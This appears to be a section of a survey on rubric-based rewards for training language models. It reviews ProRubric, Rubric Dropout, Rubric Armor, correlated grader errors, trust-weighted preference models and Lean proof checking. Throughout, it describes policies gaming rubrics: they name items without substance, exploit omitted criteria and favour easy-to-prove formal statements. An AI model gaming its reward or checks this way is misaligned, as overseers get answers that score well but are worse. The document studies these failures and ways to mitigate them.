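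The proposed method, ProRubric, has a model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the warning signs and the aspirin belong to one group and the child's age to another, the same answer scores 3/12, or 0.25. The model also rewrites each group as a single description ending in a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. Grouping alone would not penalize a dangerous dose of another medicine, because no criterion covers doses. A failure clause about unsafe doses would, if the model included one.

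Small edits to answers showed the problem with the sum even before training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the ordinary rubric score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. With ProRubric, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points, deleting the key advice lowered it by 2.2, and adding a needless test lowered it by 5.8.

The experiment then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions for 300 steps with each kind of reward. In the results below, coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A DeepSeek model graded the answers on both sets of criteria.

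| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The tighter limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, which casts some doubt on the earlier suggestion that rubric-trained answers get worse because they get longer. Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics leave out important faults, can't account for all of the loss in medicine.

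But the case for grouping in particular is weak. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score did just as well in medicine, and it needs no groups or failure clauses. Grouping had a clearer advantage in science, where rewriting the criteria also mattered. Every trained version remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness under the ordinary sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. The groups' scores are still added together, so a policy can keep earning credit from easy groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that ProRubric makes the collapse slower and smaller but doesn't stop it.

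### Changing which criteria count

Another fix is to hide parts of the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all answers to a question at that step on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable. The idea is that a trick such as opening every answer with a tidy summary earns nothing on steps that leave out the "well organized" criterion.

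They trained models of three sizes against GPT-4o-mini and checked the results with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benchmarks separate from the training questions. For the largest model, trained on science, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria hidden, it peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. Averaged over the last 200 steps, hiding half the criteria raised the score by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none.

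Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear on only a quarter of the steps. A second version, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so both disappear half the time. It improved the stronger judge's scores further at every model size.

The main objection, based on the paper's own mathematics, is that hiding criteria at random only rescales the advantage one answer has over another before standardization, when averaged over steps. The target stays the same, and the benefit comes from noise that makes narrow tricks slower to learn. If the rubric has no criterion for doses, no subset of its criteria will either. Peak scores in medicine were also nearly identical with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop would gain little there. Most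 developers don't know when to stop, so they have good reason to use a method that slows the decline and needs few extra resources. Dropout's advantage persisted in runs extended to two full passes through the data, but each condition had only one run.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each rubric for omissions before training begins. One model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect. A separate grader confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a quality judge confirms that the defect is real. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three without an accepted change. In one example, the original rubric asked only for the capital of France, so an answer that correctly named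 Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy reached just 71.7%. The number of criteria barely grew, so the loop mostly refined existing criteria instead of adding new ones.

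They then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by small margins. On one length-controlled measure, the newest of the three policies had a win rate of 42.4% when trained with the repaired rubrics and 42.2% with the next best. These are final scores from a GPT-4.1 judge, so they don't show whether the rubrics would still work if training continued.

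In the main tests, the same Gemini model acted as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. It can repair a rubric's omissions when it can detect them, but an error it judges correct will never count as a defect. *Rubric Armor* acknowledges that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. If experts judged quality instead, they would see polished wrong answers one at a time, which might prompt checks they would otherwise skip. But a physician who trusts an outdated dose would still reject the attack as a false alarm.

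A rubric can also grow during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model, o3-mini, compares pairs of answers and turns the differences into new criteria. This resembles the remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, where a person keeps revising an incomplete reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on both general and expert questions than one trained on fixed human-written rubrics. The test used fixed criteria that included none of the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from grading the policy on criteria written for it. But o3-mini could add criteria only for differences it detected.

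### Adding a second grader

Two experts might cover for each other. Suppose each misses 20% of a certain type of error, and an answer needs both their approvals. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second expert adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. In between, it depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

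both miss = 0.04 + 0.16 × ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, 12% of the errors get through, three times as many as under independence.

Experts' misses can be correlated even if the experts don't influence each other. Suppose the error comes in two equally common versions, and each expert independently misses the harder version 40% of the time and never misses the easier one. Each expert misses 20% of the errors overall, but both miss 16% of the harder version, or 8% of all the errors. Training would then favour the harder version, since only that version gets through, so an estimate of joint misses made before training is likely to be too low afterwards. Requiring two approvals also rejects more correct answers. If each expert independently approves 90% of correct answers, both will approve only 81%.

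To measure how often experts miss the same errors, researchers would need several experts to grade the same answers separately, and an independent way to tell which answers are correct. The evidence so far is mostly indirect. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that only one of ten scientists set out to check citations. If two of those ten were picked at random, there would be an 80% chance that neither had checked, and a random panel of five would have a 50% chance of including the one who did. Telling a single scientist to check citations would do more to get them checked than adding four scientists.

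The re-review of "flawless" answers supports the same conclusion. A second contractor from the same pool, working without a critique, rated only 6% of them poorly. This may mean that few were bad, or that both contractors missed the same faults. Combining different kinds of grader looks more promising. When NASA scientists and a software developer labelled problems in the same system's answers, 29 of the 49 labels came from either the scientists alone or the developer alone. A physician paired with a program that looks up current doses would likewise share fewer misses than two physicians.

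A developer could also try to learn which experts to trust. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value for each expert to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(trust × (r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, an expert with a trust of 1 prefers it about 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 prefers it half the time, and one with a trust of −1 prefers it about 12% of the time. The algorithm learns the scores and trust values together, so it can ignore experts who answer at random and reverse the choices of those who are consistently wrong. In simulations where most experts were reliable, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also trained good policies on four robot-control tasks with unreliable simulated experts.

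The method requires most of the experts to be reliable. The data look the same if every score and every trust value changes sign, so the algorithm in effect treats the larger group as the reliable one. When most of a profession believes in the old dose, the few who know the new one look unreliable. A single trust value per expert also can't represent a physician who is excellent on everything except dosing, which is the usual form of a blind spot. Hosseini and colleagues designed the method for careless or adversarial people, and it suits that problem much better than it suits blind spots.

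### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a developer can sometimes check proofs without an expert. If a policy writes its proof in Lean, a small program can check it. The program isn't affected by fatigue or fluent writing, and it checks even familiar lemmas. A sign error or an invented theorem makes the check fail. Training against such a checker can go on indefinitely without rewarding an invalid proof, unless the checking software has a bug or the policy finds a way around it. The answer key in the prover–verifier experiment was a weaker check because it compared only final answers, so it would have accepted faulty working that happened to reach the right number.

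The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. People therefore still had to compare the statements in the Lean proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts with the original problems. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied exactly from a paper may mean something different. A theorem's conditions can also contradict each other. If a theorem concerns only numbers that are both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion about them is provable because no such numbers exist.

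If the policy writes both the formal statement and the proof, a reward for completed proofs will favour statements that are easy to prove, including ones that leave out the hard part of the problem. Errors would then move from the proofs into the formal statements. Developers can avoid most of this by having experts write the statements and the policy write only the proofs.

The experts then have much less to check, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof thirty pages. But they still have to use their judgement, and the definitions behind the statement can be long. Two mathematicians could formalise the problem separately and use the computer to prove that their versions are equivalent. This would catch a mistake that only one of them made, but if both forgot the same condition, the check would still pass.
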